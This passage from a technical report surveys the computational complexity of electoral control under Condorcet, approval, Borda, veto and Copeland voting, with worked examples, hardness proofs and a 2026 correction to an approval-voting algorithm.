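Electing p takes more planning. Since p loses to c by 3–2, both deleted voters must be among the first three. But p also starts with a 3–2 lead over each of the other six candidates, b1 to b6, and must stay ahead of them all. If the chair deletes voters 1 and 3, who both rank p above b5, then p loses to b5 by 2–1. So for each of the six candidates, at least one deleted voter must rank that candidate above p. Only voters 1 and 2 meet this condition, and their sets are the exact cover. A chair who could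 always find the right voters to delete, even with hundreds of elements and sets, could also solve Exact Cover by Three-Sets.

### Splitting the voters

In the seven-voter election, the chair can put voters 1 and 7 in one group and everyone else in the other. In the first group, candidates a and c tie with one vote each, so nobody wins. In the second group, b beats both a and c by three votes to two. Candidate b is therefore the only finalist and wins the election, although b loses to both a and c by four votes to three among all seven voters.

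Such a split must keep c from winning either group. If c wins one, c goes on to the final, where all seven vote, and beats any winner of the other group. In each group, some rival must therefore at least tie with c. It must be a different rival in each group, because a rival who at least tied with c in both would at least tie with c overall.

The algorithm goes through every pair of rivals a and b, and tests whether a can at least tie with c in the first group while b does so in the second. For each pair, it counts four types of voter:

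| Type | Position of c | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | above both a and b | 3 |
| L | below both a and b | 2 |
| A | below a, above b | 1 |
| B | below b, above a | 1 |

The pair works exactly when

W − L ≤ A + B.

In the example this is 3 − 2 ≤ 1 + 1, which is true.

If the inequality holds, the chair puts all the voters of type A in the first group, together with an equal number of type W (or all of type W, if there are fewer), and everyone else in the second. Then a beats or ties with c in the first group. If no voters of type W are left over, nobody in the second group prefers c to b. Otherwise, W − A voters there prefer c to b and L + B prefer b to c, and the inequality guarantees that L + B is at least W − A. In the example, this produces the split described above, with voter 7 and one supporter of c in the first group.

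If the inequality fails, no split can work for this pair. Consider the sum of a's margin over c in the first group and b's margin over c in the second. Each voter of type L adds one to this sum and each voter of type W subtracts one, whichever group they are in. Each voter of type A or B adds at most one. The sum is therefore at most L + A + B − W, which is negative, so at least one of the two rivals loses to c in their group.

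Every voter belongs to exactly one of the four types, so the inequality holds exactly when at most half of all voters rank c above both a and b. With three candidates, c is therefore safe only if more than half of the voters rank c first. With 100 candidates, the chair has 4,851 pairs to test, which a computer can do almost instantly.

The difficulty that ties-promote causes under plurality cannot arise here, because a group never sends more than one candidate to the final.

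A chair who wants p to win again faces a problem close to deleting voters. Faliszewski and colleagues build an election in which p beats only one other candidate, s, in the full electorate. They follow the 1992 convention that each group must produce a winner, so p can win the final only against s. The chair has to move some voters out of p's group so that p wins it, but s wins the other group only if at most k of these voters move there. The voters moved to the second group are in effect the deleted voters, and choosing them correctly again requires an exact cover.

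### Adding a candidate

A chair who can add candidates needs only one spoiler from the pool who ties with c or beats c head to head. If there is none, c still beats everyone even if the whole pool runs, because the result between two candidates does not depend on who else is on the ballot. With 100 possible spoilers, the chair therefore checks 100 contests instead of 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Adding candidates never helps a constructive chair, since the chosen candidate still has to beat everyone already on the ballot.

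### Why removing candidates cannot stop c

Condorcet voting is immune to the other three destructive attacks because it satisfies a condition that Hemaspaandra and colleagues call Unique-WARP, the "unique" version of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference:

If a candidate is the only winner in a field of candidates, they are also the only winner in any smaller field drawn from it that includes them.

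The proof for Condorcet voting is that if c beats every other candidate in the larger field, c also beats every other candidate in any subset of it.

Immunity to deleting candidates follows immediately. The chair may not delete c, so c is in whatever field remains and wins it.

In partition of candidates, c either goes straight to the final or takes part in the preliminary round. The preliminary round contains only original candidates, so if c is in it, c wins it alone and advances. The final also contains only original candidates, so c wins that too. In a run-off partition, c starts in one of two preliminary rounds, and the same argument applies.

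Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used the axiom to show that adding candidates never helps a constructive chair, though they did not specify how the axiom treats ties for first place. Approval voting also satisfies the axiom. Plurality does not. In the four-candidate election at the start of the report, c is the only winner when all four run but loses to a when only those two run.

The axiom protects c only if c is already the Condorcet winner, so a constructive chair can succeed with the same three actions. To elect p by deleting candidates, the chair removes every rival p does not beat, if the limit allows it, and these may include the Condorcet winner. In the seven-voter election, if the chair deletes c, a beats b by four votes to three and wins.

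*Control in the Presence of Manipulators* explains that a constructive chair needs to try only one plan for either kind of candidate partition. The chair keeps candidate p out of a preliminary round among all the others. In the final, p needs to beat only the winner of that round, or stands alone if there was no winner. In the three-voter circle from the beginning of this section, the chair can elect a by making b and c meet first, since b beats c and then loses to a. The chair can elect b or c in the same way.

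If this partition fails, no other partition works. In that case some candidate d beats all the others except possibly p, and p does not beat d. If p and d are in the same preliminary round, p cannot win it. Otherwise d reaches the final, so p cannot win the final.

A Condorcet winner wins under every partition, so the chair cannot use partitioning to make that candidate lose or to elect anyone else. Partitioning therefore helps a chair seeking constructive control only when the original election has no Condorcet winner.

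### When nobody wins

Many successful attempts at destructive control leave the election without a winner. If the chair deletes voter 1 from the seven-voter election, all three contests end 3–3 and nobody is elected. To make candidate a win, the chair has to delete two voters, such as voters 3 and 5. Candidate a then beats c 3–2 and b 4–1.

An attack that adds or deletes as few voters as possible always leaves no Condorcet winner. Suppose the smallest successful plan deletes s voters. Then c began with a margin of at least s over every rival, so deleting s voters cannot put any rival ahead of c, and no rival can become the Condorcet winner. The same is true of adding voters, because any rival who trails c by less than s has too few supporters in the pool to close the gap.

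If the chair adds a spoiler, only that spoiler can replace c as the winner, because every original rival still loses to c. If the spoiler beats c but loses to one of the original rivals, nobody wins.

The definition of a voting rule allows an empty set of winners, so the possibility that no one wins is not a formal objection to the results. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) therefore calls Condorcet voting "a quite legal election system". In practice, however, elections for a city council or school board have to fill the seat.

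Public elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić found one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and in all 328 Australian elections they examined. Only 73.62% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one. These polls are typically much smaller, averaging 33 ballots among those with a Condorcet winner. A chair who leaves an election without a Condorcet winner would therefore probably attract more attention in a public election than in an online poll.

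One of the two American exceptions, the 2022 election for an Oakland school board seat, had no Condorcet winner. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If only Hutchinson and Resnick had run and the voters had ranked them in the same order, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner. A chair who wanted to block Hutchinson under Condorcet voting could have done so by adding Manigo.

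In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. The other two candidates lost to all three. Without Gordon, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner.

Both seats were nevertheless filled, because both cities use instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers their ballots to the voters' next choices. Worlobah won in Minneapolis. Arab was 19 votes behind in the certified totals and requested a recount, for which officials examined all 9,799 ballots (City of Minneapolis, *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results*, 2021). In Oakland, officials first declared Resnick the winner because of an error in the counting software's settings (McCune, *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*,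 2023). After correcting the error, they announced that Hutchinson had won by 256 votes.

Whether a destructive chair benefits from an election with no winner depends on what happens next. If a committee keeps its current policy when no proposal wins, a chair who prefers that policy gets what they want. If the committee votes again, the chair has delayed the decision, but c may win the second vote.

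If the rules require someone other than c to win, adding candidates is still easy to plan, because the chair can check whether any single spoiler beats everyone on the original ballot. If a larger set of spoilers produces a winner other than c, that winner would also win if it were the only spoiler added, by the same axiom as before. To succeed by adding or deleting voters, the chair has to make some rival beat every other candidate. This is the constructive problem, which is NP-hard for a given rival, and the fast algorithms for blocking c do not solve it.

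An election can also use a rule, such as the Schulze method or ranked pairs, that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and still chooses a winner if there is not. Todd and Volić calculate that both rules would have elected Hutchinson in Oakland, despite the loss to Manigo. Adding Manigo would therefore have stopped Hutchinson from winning under Condorcet voting, but not under either of these rules.

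## Approval voting

Under approval voting, each voter says yes or no to every candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A voter may approve one candidate, several, all or none. Here is an election with seven voters:

| Number of voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, c |
| 3 | b, c |
| 1 | a |
| 1 | a, b |

Candidate c wins with five approvals, against four each for a and b.

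Hemaspaandra and colleagues classified approval voting for both goals:

| Action | Destructive chair | Constructive chair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Partition of voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Adding candidates | vulnerable | immune |
| Deleting candidates | immune | vulnerable |
| Partition of candidates | immune | vulnerable under TE, immune under TP |
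| Run-off partition of candidates | immune | vulnerable under TE, immune under TP |

Approval voting has the same destructive results as Condorcet voting, and its constructive results differ only for the two types of candidate partition under TP. Fallback voting and normalized range voting, which extend approval ballots, offer more protection. When *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* appeared, these two rules had the most resistances and immunities of any rule across 22 types of control.

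### Changing the candidates

In this model, each voter has already decided whether to approve each possible candidate, including the spoilers, so adding or removing one candidate doesn't change the other candidates' approval totals. As under Condorcet voting, the chair only has to look for a single spoiler who can stop c, in this case one with at least as many approvals as c.

Deleting or partitioning candidates never stops c from winning, because approval voting also satisfies the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. A candidate with more approvals than every rival still has the most approvals when some of those rivals are removed.

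Real voters may change whom they approve when the set of candidates changes. Someone who approves the better half of the field might stop approving c when a much better candidate enters, or when a much worse one withdraws. The immunity results do not apply to voters who do this.

A constructive chair can sometimes use a tie to eliminate stronger candidates. Suppose candidates a and b have two approvals each and c has one. If the chair holds a preliminary round between a and b under TE, the tie eliminates both, and c is alone in the final. This works whenever at least two rivals share the highest total. Under TP, everyone with the highest total always advances, so the chair cannot make anyone else win.

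The same method works against c in the nonunique-winner model. If a and c share first place, a preliminary round between them under TE eliminates both, so c goes from joint winner to loser. Under TE, approval voting is therefore immune to destructive partition of candidates only in the unique-winner model.

In that model, all four destructive problems of this kind (partition or run-off partition, TE or TP) have the same answer, because the chair can stop c from being the sole winner exactly when c is already not the sole winner. In *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022), Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues looked for all such coincidences among the 44 standard control types. Seven pairs of types are identical under every voting rule, and they found another 14 that are identical under approval voting. Plurality has no pairs beyond the seven. According to *Search versus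 Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022), all the coincidences involve partitions.

### Stopping c by adding or deleting voters

A voter affects c's lead over a rival only by approving exactly one of the two. When deleting voters, the chair picks c's closest rival and deletes voters who approve c but not that rival, one for each approval in c's lead. There are always enough of these voters, because c's lead is their number minus the number who approve the rival but not c. In the seven-voter election, deleting one of the voters who approve b and c leaves c and a tied with four approvals each.

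Adding voters works as it does under Condorcet voting, except that the new voters must approve the chosen rival but not c. Both methods again change as few voters as possible.

The rival who catches up with c does not have to win the election, because the chair does not care whether a third candidate gets more approvals than both.

### Why making a candidate win is harder

As under Condorcet voting, a constructive chair who wants candidate w to win has to make w beat every rival at once. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* writes this task as a list of conditions, one for each rival who has at least as many approvals as w. If a rival leads w by three, for example, the chair must add at least four voters who approve w but not that rival. The same added voters have to satisfy every condition, and a voter who helps w against one rival may approve another, in which case the vote doesn't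 help w against that second rival.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete by a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, the problem, also used for Condorcet voting, of covering 3k elements exactly once with k three-element sets. For a small example, let k = 3, with elements b1 to b9 and four sets. Each element becomes a rival of w, and each set becomes a voter in the pool:

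| Voter in the pool | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | w, b1, b2, b3 |
| 2 | w, b4, b5, b6 |
| 3 | w, b7, b8, b9 |
| 4 | w, b1, b4, b7 |

There is one registered voter, who approves all nine rivals but not w, and the chair may add at most three voters. Adding voters 1, 2 and 3, who form the exact cover, gives w three approvals and every rival two, so w wins. No other choice makes w the only winner. For example, if the chair adds voter 4 instead of voter 1, b4 and b7 also reach three approvals and tie with w.

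In general, the election starts with k − 2 registered voters who approve every rival but not w. Adding k voters from the pool gives w k approvals. A rival who gains one approval ends with k − 1, but a rival who gains two ties with w. The k new voters give the rivals 3k approvals, and there are 3k rivals, so each must gain exactly one. The new voters' sets then form an exact cover.

Adding fewer than k voters never works. Any rival whom a new voter approves has at least k − 1 approvals, and w has no more than that.

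A destructive chair could easily undo the result in the example. Once voters 1, 2 and 3 have registered, deleting any one of them leaves w and six rivals tied at two approvals each.

*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* gives another reduction, from the problem of covering all the elements with as few sets as possible, where the sets may overlap and have any size. Nobody is registered at first, and each voter in the pool approves w and every rival except those in one set. Candidate w wins alone exactly when each rival is missing from at least one added ballot, which means that the chosen sets cover all the rivals. (A fast algorithm can still find a plan that is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.)

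The proof for deleting voters is similar. Each of the n sets has one voter, who approves the three rivals in that set. Another n voters approve w and enough rivals to give every candidate exactly n approvals. Deleting a supporter of w never helps, so the chair must delete voters who represent sets. Each rival must lose at least one approval, and each deletion takes one approval from only three rivals. Since there are k deletions and 3k rivals, the deleted voters must again represent an exact cover.

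Splitting the voters to make w win is also NP-complete. Under TP, the proof adds two candidates, x and y, and arranges the votes so that every candidate except x ties with w in the full electorate. This means w can be the sole winner of the final only if x is the only opponent. For w to win one group, the chair has to move voters into the other group whose sets together cover all the rivals, and x must win that other group. These voters also approve y, who would tie or beat x there if more than k of them moved. The cover can therefore use at most k sets, so it must be exact.

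Under TE, Hemaspaandra and colleagues change the votes so that x and y tie in the second group when exactly k of these voters move there. The tie eliminates both, so w is alone in the final. If more than k move, y wins the group and then beats w.

### Splitting the voters to stop c

If c has the most approvals in the full electorate, c wins any final that includes c. The chair must therefore eliminate c in both groups. A tie for first place is enough under TE, but under TP, in each group, some rival must have more approvals than c.

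As under Condorcet voting, the algorithm tries every pair of rivals, with a to stop c in the first group and b in the second, and counts four types of voter:

| Type | Approves | Does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| W | c | a, b |
| L | a, b | c |
| A | a | b, c |
| B | b | a, c |

Approvals for other candidates do not matter. The chair puts voters who approve a and c but not b in the first group, where they add one approval each to a and c and so do not change the gap between them. Voters who approve b and c but not a go in the second group for the same reason. Voters who approve all three or none can go in either group.

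Under TE, the pair works exactly when

W − L ≤ A + B,

the same inequality as for Condorcet voting. Take an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues with ten voters, of whom four approve only c, three approve only a, and three approve only b. The inequality holds, since 4 ≤ 6. The chair can put a's three supporters in one group with three of c's, which produces a tie that eliminates both candidates. In the other group, b beats c by three approvals to one and goes on to win.

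This split fails under TP, because c advances from the tie and wins the final with four approvals to three each for a and b. The chair should instead put two of c's supporters in each group. Then a and b each win a group by three to two, and they tie in a final without c.

Since a and b must each lead c by at least one approval under TP, their two leads must add up to at least two. No split can make the sum larger than A + B + L − W, so a successful attack requires

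W − L ≤ A + B − 2.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the chair also needs a voter in each group who can put the rival ahead. The published algorithm handled this second requirement incorrectly.

### The 2026 correction

In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction to the TP algorithm from the 2007 journal version of *Anyone but Him*, after Kerstin Neu found an example on which it fails. Besides the inequality above, the old test required both A and B to be greater than zero, so the algorithm rejected any pair of rivals for which A or B was zero.

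The counterexample is the seven-voter election that opens this section. One voter approves only a, one approves a and b but not c, and nobody approves only b or only c. So A = 1, L = 1, and B and W are zero. The inequality holds, since both sides equal −1. But because B is zero and a and b are c's only rivals, the old algorithm reports that no split can stop c.

This split does:

| Group | Voters | a | b | c |
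|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | two who approve a and c, one who approves a | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | three who approve b and c, one who approves a and b | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Candidate a wins the first group and b wins the second, so c does not reach the final. In the final, a and b each receive four approvals from the seven voters and tie for first place, although c had five approvals in the original election.

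The old test overlooked that a voter of type L, who approves both a and b but not c, can put either rival ahead of c, depending on the group. In the counterexample, this voter gives b the lead in the second group even though nobody approves b alone.

The two tests compare as follows:

| Test | The pair works if W − L ≤ A + B − 2 and |
|---|---|
| Old | A > 0 and B > 0 |
| Corrected | either A > 0 and B > 0, or L > 0 |

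If L and B are both zero, nobody approves b without also approving c, so b cannot lead c in any group. The same is true of a if L and A are both zero. In every other case where the inequality holds, the chair can find a split.

Suppose that A is zero but L is not. The chair puts one voter of type L in the first group, where a then leads by one, and all the other voters of types L, W and B in the second group. There b leads c by B + L − 1 − W, which is at least one by the inequality. This plan also works if A and B are both zero. If only B is zero, the argument is the same with the names exchanged.

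If A and B are both positive, let b be the rival with fewer sole supporters, or either rival if they tie, so that B ≤ A. The chair adds type W voters to the second group until b's lead is down to one or they run out. The chair puts any left over in the first group with all the type L voters, and the inequality ensures that a still leads there.

The old test could also fail when neither rival had a supporter who approved no one else. Suppose three voters approve a and c, three approve b and c, and two approve a and b. Candidate c wins with six approvals, against five each for a and b. If the chair puts the supporters of a and c in one group, the supporters of b and c in the other, and one of the remaining two voters in each, c loses both groups by four to three.

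Every split the old algorithm produced stops c, but it sometimes reported that c was safe when a successful split existed. The published TE test for plurality made the opposite error, sometimes reporting that a successful split existed when none did.

Approval voting is still vulnerable to destructive partition of voters under TP, because the corrected test runs in polynomial time and finds a successful partition whenever one exists. The correction does not affect the TE algorithm.

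## The Borda count

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below them. With four candidates, a first place is worth three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place nothing. The candidate with the most points wins.

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the method in 1770 for electing members of the French Academy of Sciences, which used it for about two decades. *A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control* (Neveling, 2021) quotes Borda's reply to the charge that voters could gain by lying: "My scheme is intended only for honest men."

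Here is an election with five voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, c, b, d |
| 2 | c, b, d, a |

Candidate c wins with 12 points, against 9 for a, 7 for b and 2 for d. Three of the five voters rank a first, so a would have won under plurality or Condorcet voting. Under Borda, a loses because the other two voters rank a last and nobody ranks c below second.

The table shows how hard each kind of control is in the unique-winner model:

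| Action | Destructive chair | Constructive chair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | resistant |
| Adding candidates, with or without a limit | vulnerable | resistant |
| Deleting candidates | vulnerable | resistant |
| Partition of voters | vulnerable under TE, resistant under TP | resistant |
| Partition of candidates | vulnerable under TE, resistant under TP | resistant |
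| Run-off partition of candidates | vulnerable under TE, resistant under TP | resistant |

According to *Control in Computational Social Choice*, Russel's 2007 master's thesis gave fast algorithms for destructive control of Borda elections by adding and deleting voters. Loreggia and colleagues found them in 2015 for deleting candidates and for adding a limited number of candidates. In 2021, Neveling and Jörg Rothe settled the case of adding an unlimited number of candidates, along with all but one of the twelve partition problems.

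### Deleting and adding voters

To stop c from winning, the chair can again consider the rivals one at a time. The lead of c over a given rival is the sum, over all voters, of the points each voter gives c minus the points they give the rival.

In the example, c leads a by three points. Each of the three voters who rank a first and c second reduces that lead by one point, and each of the two who rank c first and a last adds three. The chair should delete one of the two voters who rank c first. This leaves a and c tied on nine points, so c is no longer the unique winner. In the nonunique-winner model, the chair has to delete both, and a then wins with nine points to c's six.

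In general, the chair sorts the voters by how much each contributes to c's lead over a rival, largest first, and deletes them in that order until the lead is gone. No other choice of the same number of voters reduces the lead further, because removing one voter does not change what the others contribute. The chair repeats this for every rival and uses the plan with the fewest deletions. With 100 candidates, the chair sorts the voters 99 times.

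Deleting one voter can lower c's lead over a rival by as much as m − 1 points, where m is the number of candidates, so unlike under plurality, it matters which of c's supporters the chair removes. Deleting a voter who ranks c first and the rival second lowers the lead by only one point.

For adding voters, the chair sorts the pool instead and registers the people who give the rival the largest advantage over c.

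### Deleting and adding candidates

A Borda score is also a sum over opponents. Since a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks them above somebody, c's score is the number of voters who prefer c to a, plus the number who prefer c to b, and so on. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who prefer x to y. Then c's lead over a is

N(c, a) − N(a, c) + the sum of N(c, e) − N(a, e) over every other candidate e.

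The first two terms are the pairwise margin of c over a, which the chair cannot change while both are running. Each remaining candidate e contributes the same amount whoever else is on the ballot. In the example, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1. All five voters prefer c to b but only three prefer a to b, so b contributes +2. The same is true of d, so the total is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3.

The chair therefore deletes the candidates who contribute most to c's lead. Deleting b or d alone leaves c ahead of a by seven points to six. Deleting both leaves only a and c, and a wins by three points to two.

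When adding candidates, the chair looks for spoilers whose contribution is negative because more voters rank the rival above the spoiler than rank c above the spoiler. If there is no limit, the chair adds every such spoiler. If the limit is k, the chair adds the k with the most negative contributions, or all such spoilers if there are fewer than k. The rival may also come from the pool, and then takes up one of the k places.

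Under Borda, spoilers often help candidates with similar supporters, rather than hurting them as they do under plurality. Suppose only a and c are running, a leads by three points to two, and the chair wants a to lose. Adding b makes c win by seven points to six. The two voters who prefer c to a also prefer b to a, but every voter ranks b below c, so adding b gives c five more points and a only three.

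### Electing a particular candidate

The same sums apply to the lead that a constructive chair's preferred candidate needs over each rival, but a single set of changes has to work against every rival at once, as under Condorcet and approval voting.

Neveling and Rothe's proof for unlimited adding shows how the requirements for different rivals conflict. It is a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, the covering problem from the Condorcet and approval proofs. Take an instance with twelve elements, so that an exact cover has four sets. Each element becomes a candidate on the ballot, and each set becomes a spoiler. Two more candidates are on the ballot: p, whom the chair wants to elect, and u. The votes have these effects:

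| | Before any spoiler enters | Effect of each added spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| p's lead over an element | 0 | +1 if the spoiler's set contains the element, otherwise 0 |
| p's lead over u | 14 | −3 |

No spoiler ever scores as high as p. For p to win alone, every element must belong to the set of at least one added spoiler, which takes at least four spoilers. But p leads u by two points after four additions and trails by one after five. The chair must therefore add exactly four spoilers, whose sets cover all twelve elements without overlapping. Finding them is the hard covering problem.

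A chair who wanted to stop p from winning would not have this difficulty. Once p was winning with four spoilers on the ballot, adding any fifth spoiler would put u ahead.

A small limit on the number of changes does not remove the difficulty. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) classifies constructive control by deleting voters, or by adding or deleting candidates, as W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of changes. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, these problems are therefore not fixed-parameter tractable. A chair limited to three changes can still try every set of three, but the exponent in the running time of this search grows with the limit.

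### Other positional scoring rules

Borda belongs to a family called positional scoring rules. Such a rule fixes a list of values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, and each voter gives σᵢ points to the candidate in position i. The best-known members are:

| Rule | Points, from first place to last |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, …, 0 |
| k-approval | 1 for the first k places, 0 for the rest |
| Borda | m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0 |
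| k-veto | 0 for the last k places, 1 for the rest |
| Veto (k-veto with k = 1) | 1, …, 1, 0 |

Unlike approval voting, k-approval requires each voter to rank all the candidates and support exactly k of them. Under veto, the winner is the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last.

Destructive control by adding or deleting voters is easy under every positional scoring rule whose point values are quick to compute, because the method used for Borda still works. Each voter contributes a fixed amount to c's lead over a rival, so the chair can sort the voters by that amount and choose those whose addition or deletion reduces the lead most.

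The method for candidates does not carry over. Under veto, deleting a candidate whom some voters rank last shifts their vetoes to whoever is next to last, and that depends on who else is still running. The five-voter election shows the difference:

| Candidates deleted | c's lead over a under Borda | c's lead over a under veto |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 2 |
| b and d | −1 | −1 |

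Under Borda, each deletion reduces the lead by two points, whether or not the other is made. Under veto, neither deletion alone changes the lead, but together they reverse it, because the three voters who ranked d last then veto c. A chair who tested each deletion separately under veto would conclude that both were useless.

*Towards Completing the Puzzle* (Erdélyi, Reger and Yang, 2019) lists destructive control by adding or deleting candidates as NP-complete for k-approval and k-veto, for every fixed k. Borda, whose scores depend on the full ranking, is therefore easier to attack in these ways than rules that only divide each ranking into two parts.

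For a constructive chair who adds or deletes voters, the difficulty depends on k. Only some voters are worth adding or deleting, and what matters is how many of the chosen candidate p's rivals each of them affects:

| Action | Voters worth adding or deleting | Hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, k-approval | approve p and k − 1 rivals | k = 4 |
| Deleting, k-approval | approve k rivals but not p | k = 3 |
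| Adding, k-veto | veto k rivals but not p | k = 3 |
| Deleting, k-veto | veto p and k − 1 rivals | k = 4 |

In each row, the problem becomes hard when a useful voter affects three rivals. If each useful voter affects only two, the chair can draw the rivals as points and the voters as lines joining them. The chair must then choose lines so that no point has too many, or too few, which polynomial-time matching and covering algorithms can do. Erdélyi and colleagues use such an algorithm for a chair who replaces voters under 2-veto. With three rivals per voter, each voter corresponds to a three-element set instead of a line, and the chair again faces an exact cover problem.

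The last row differs from the table in *Towards Completing the Puzzle*, which lists deleting voters as NP-complete already for 3-veto. That entry cannot be right unless P = NP. Under 3-veto, a voter worth deleting vetoes p and two rivals, and the deletions can remove only a certain number of vetoes from each rival. For any given number of deletions, a matching algorithm can therefore find a suitable set of voters if one exists.

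### Splitting the candidates under Borda

If the chair of the five-voter election holds a preliminary round between a and c, a eliminates c by three points to two. Candidate b then wins the final against a and d, with seven points to a's six and d's two, even though all five voters prefer c to b.

Under TE, the chair can find such a partition with the method for deleting candidates, with no limit on deletions except that c and one rival must remain. If c fails to win alone in some set of candidates, the chair makes that set the preliminary round, where c loses or ties and is eliminated. If there is no such set, c wins every round outright, so no partition can succeed. The same test works for run-off partition.

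Under TP, a tie no longer eliminates c in the preliminary round. If c can be tied but never beaten, the chair must get exactly the right opponents into the final to tie c there. Neveling and Rothe proved that this problem is NP-complete for both kinds of candidate partition.

Their proof for run-off partition starts from an exact cover instance with 3k elements. The candidates are c, a rival r, one candidate for each element and one for each set. Candidate c ties with r only in a final that contains r, all the element candidates and no set candidates. Against any other opponents, c wins alone. The chair must therefore put r and all the element candidates in the group without c and make them tie for first place there.

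Without any set candidates in that group, r leads every element by (3k + 1)(3k + 2) points, or 56 when k = 2. Each set candidate the chair puts there removes exactly this lead over the three elements in its set. An element stays behind r if it is in none of the chosen sets and overtakes r if it is in two, so r and the elements all tie only if the chosen sets form an exact cover. The set candidates score less than r, so they are eliminated as required.

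In the nonunique-winner model, both problems become easy. A tie in the final doesn't help the chair, who needs a set of candidates in which some rival beats c outright. If such a set exists, the chair can use it as the preliminary round, which eliminates c even under TP. If no such set exists, c is among the winners of every round. This is a rare case in which the choice of winner model determines whether a control problem is easy or hard.

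Under TP in the unique-winner model, the two kinds of candidate partition can also give different answers. Neveling and Rothe give an example with three voters. Two rank the candidates c, a, b, and one ranks them a, b, c. Candidates c and a tie with four points each, and b has one. In an ordinary partition, the chair can leave the preliminary round empty and keep the tie. In a run-off partition, one of a and b always drops out in the first round, and c then beats the other by two points to one.

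### Splitting the voters under Borda and veto

If the chair of the five-voter election separates the voters by their first choice, a wins one group and c wins the other. Only these two reach the final, where a wins by three points to two. Russel proved that under TE, a chair can quickly decide whether a successful split exists. Neveling and Rothe proved that under TP, the problem is NP-complete, using elections in which c is always the sole winner of one group. The chair can then stop c only by forcing a tie between one particular rival and all the element candidates in the other group, which again requires an exact cover.

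*Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* proves that under veto voting with TE, the chair can make c lose by splitting the voters in any election with at least three candidates, even if every voter ranks c first. The chair picks any rival and puts the voters who veto that rival in one group and everyone else in the other. In the first group, nobody vetoes c or any third candidate, so they tie and TE eliminates them. In the second group, nobody vetoes the rival, so c can at best tie, and TE eliminates c there too.

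A constructive chair can do nearly as well, electing p under TE whenever there are at least three candidates and each rival has at least one veto. The chair puts the voters who veto p in one group, where all the rivals tie and drop out. In the other group, p has no vetoes and every rival has at least one, so p wins and is the only candidate in the final. If some rival has no vetoes, p cannot win either group outright, and the attack fails.

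Under veto, splitting the candidates is harder for a chair who wants to elect p. The same paper proves that constructive run-off partition of candidates is NP-complete under TE, because changing a group's members can again move vetoes from one candidate to another.

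## Copeland and Llull voting

Copeland voting compares every pair of candidates head to head. In each contest, the candidate whom more than half of the voters prefer gets one point, and the other gets none. If they tie, both get α points, where α is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The candidate with the most points wins.

"Copeland voting" usually means α = 0.5, though some authors use the name for α = 0. When α = 1, a tie is worth as much as a win, and the rule is called Llull voting. The group stage of the football World Cup gives three points for a win and one for a draw, which is in effect α = 1/3.

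These rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but unlike Condorcet voting they also elect somebody if there is not.

Copeland described the method in seminar notes in 1951, but Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and philosopher, had proposed the α = 1 version in the thirteenth century for choosing abbots, abbesses and bishops. Llull also let voters judge each pair of candidates separately, so a voter could prefer a to b, b to d, and d to a. The results below hold whether or not voters may have such cyclic preferences.

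Here is an election with six voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, e, f, d |
| 1 | c, f, d, e |
| 2 | f, e, d, c |
| 2 | d, c, e, f |

With α = 0.5, the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Against c | Against d | Against e | Against f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| e | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
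| f | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |

Candidate c wins, despite losing to d by four votes to two.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control*, classified every standard type of control for every rational α from 0 to 1:

| Action | Destructive chair | Constructive chair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding voters | resistant | resistant |
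| Deleting voters | resistant | resistant |
| Partition of voters, TE or TP | resistant | resistant |
| Adding candidates, with a limit | vulnerable | resistant |
| Adding candidates, without a limit | vulnerable | resistant if 0 < α < 1, vulnerable if α = 0 or α = 1 |
| Deleting candidates | vulnerable | resistant |
| Partition of candidates, TE or TP | vulnerable | resistant |
| Run-off partition of candidates, TE or TP | vulnerable | resistant |

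The table is the same in both winner models. The value of α matters in only one place, and never for a destructive chair.

### Stopping c by changing the candidates

A Copeland score is a sum over opponents, as a Borda score is. Write s(x, y) for the points x gets against y. Then c's lead over d is

s(c, d) − s(d, c) + the sum of s(c, e) − s(d, e) over every other candidate e.

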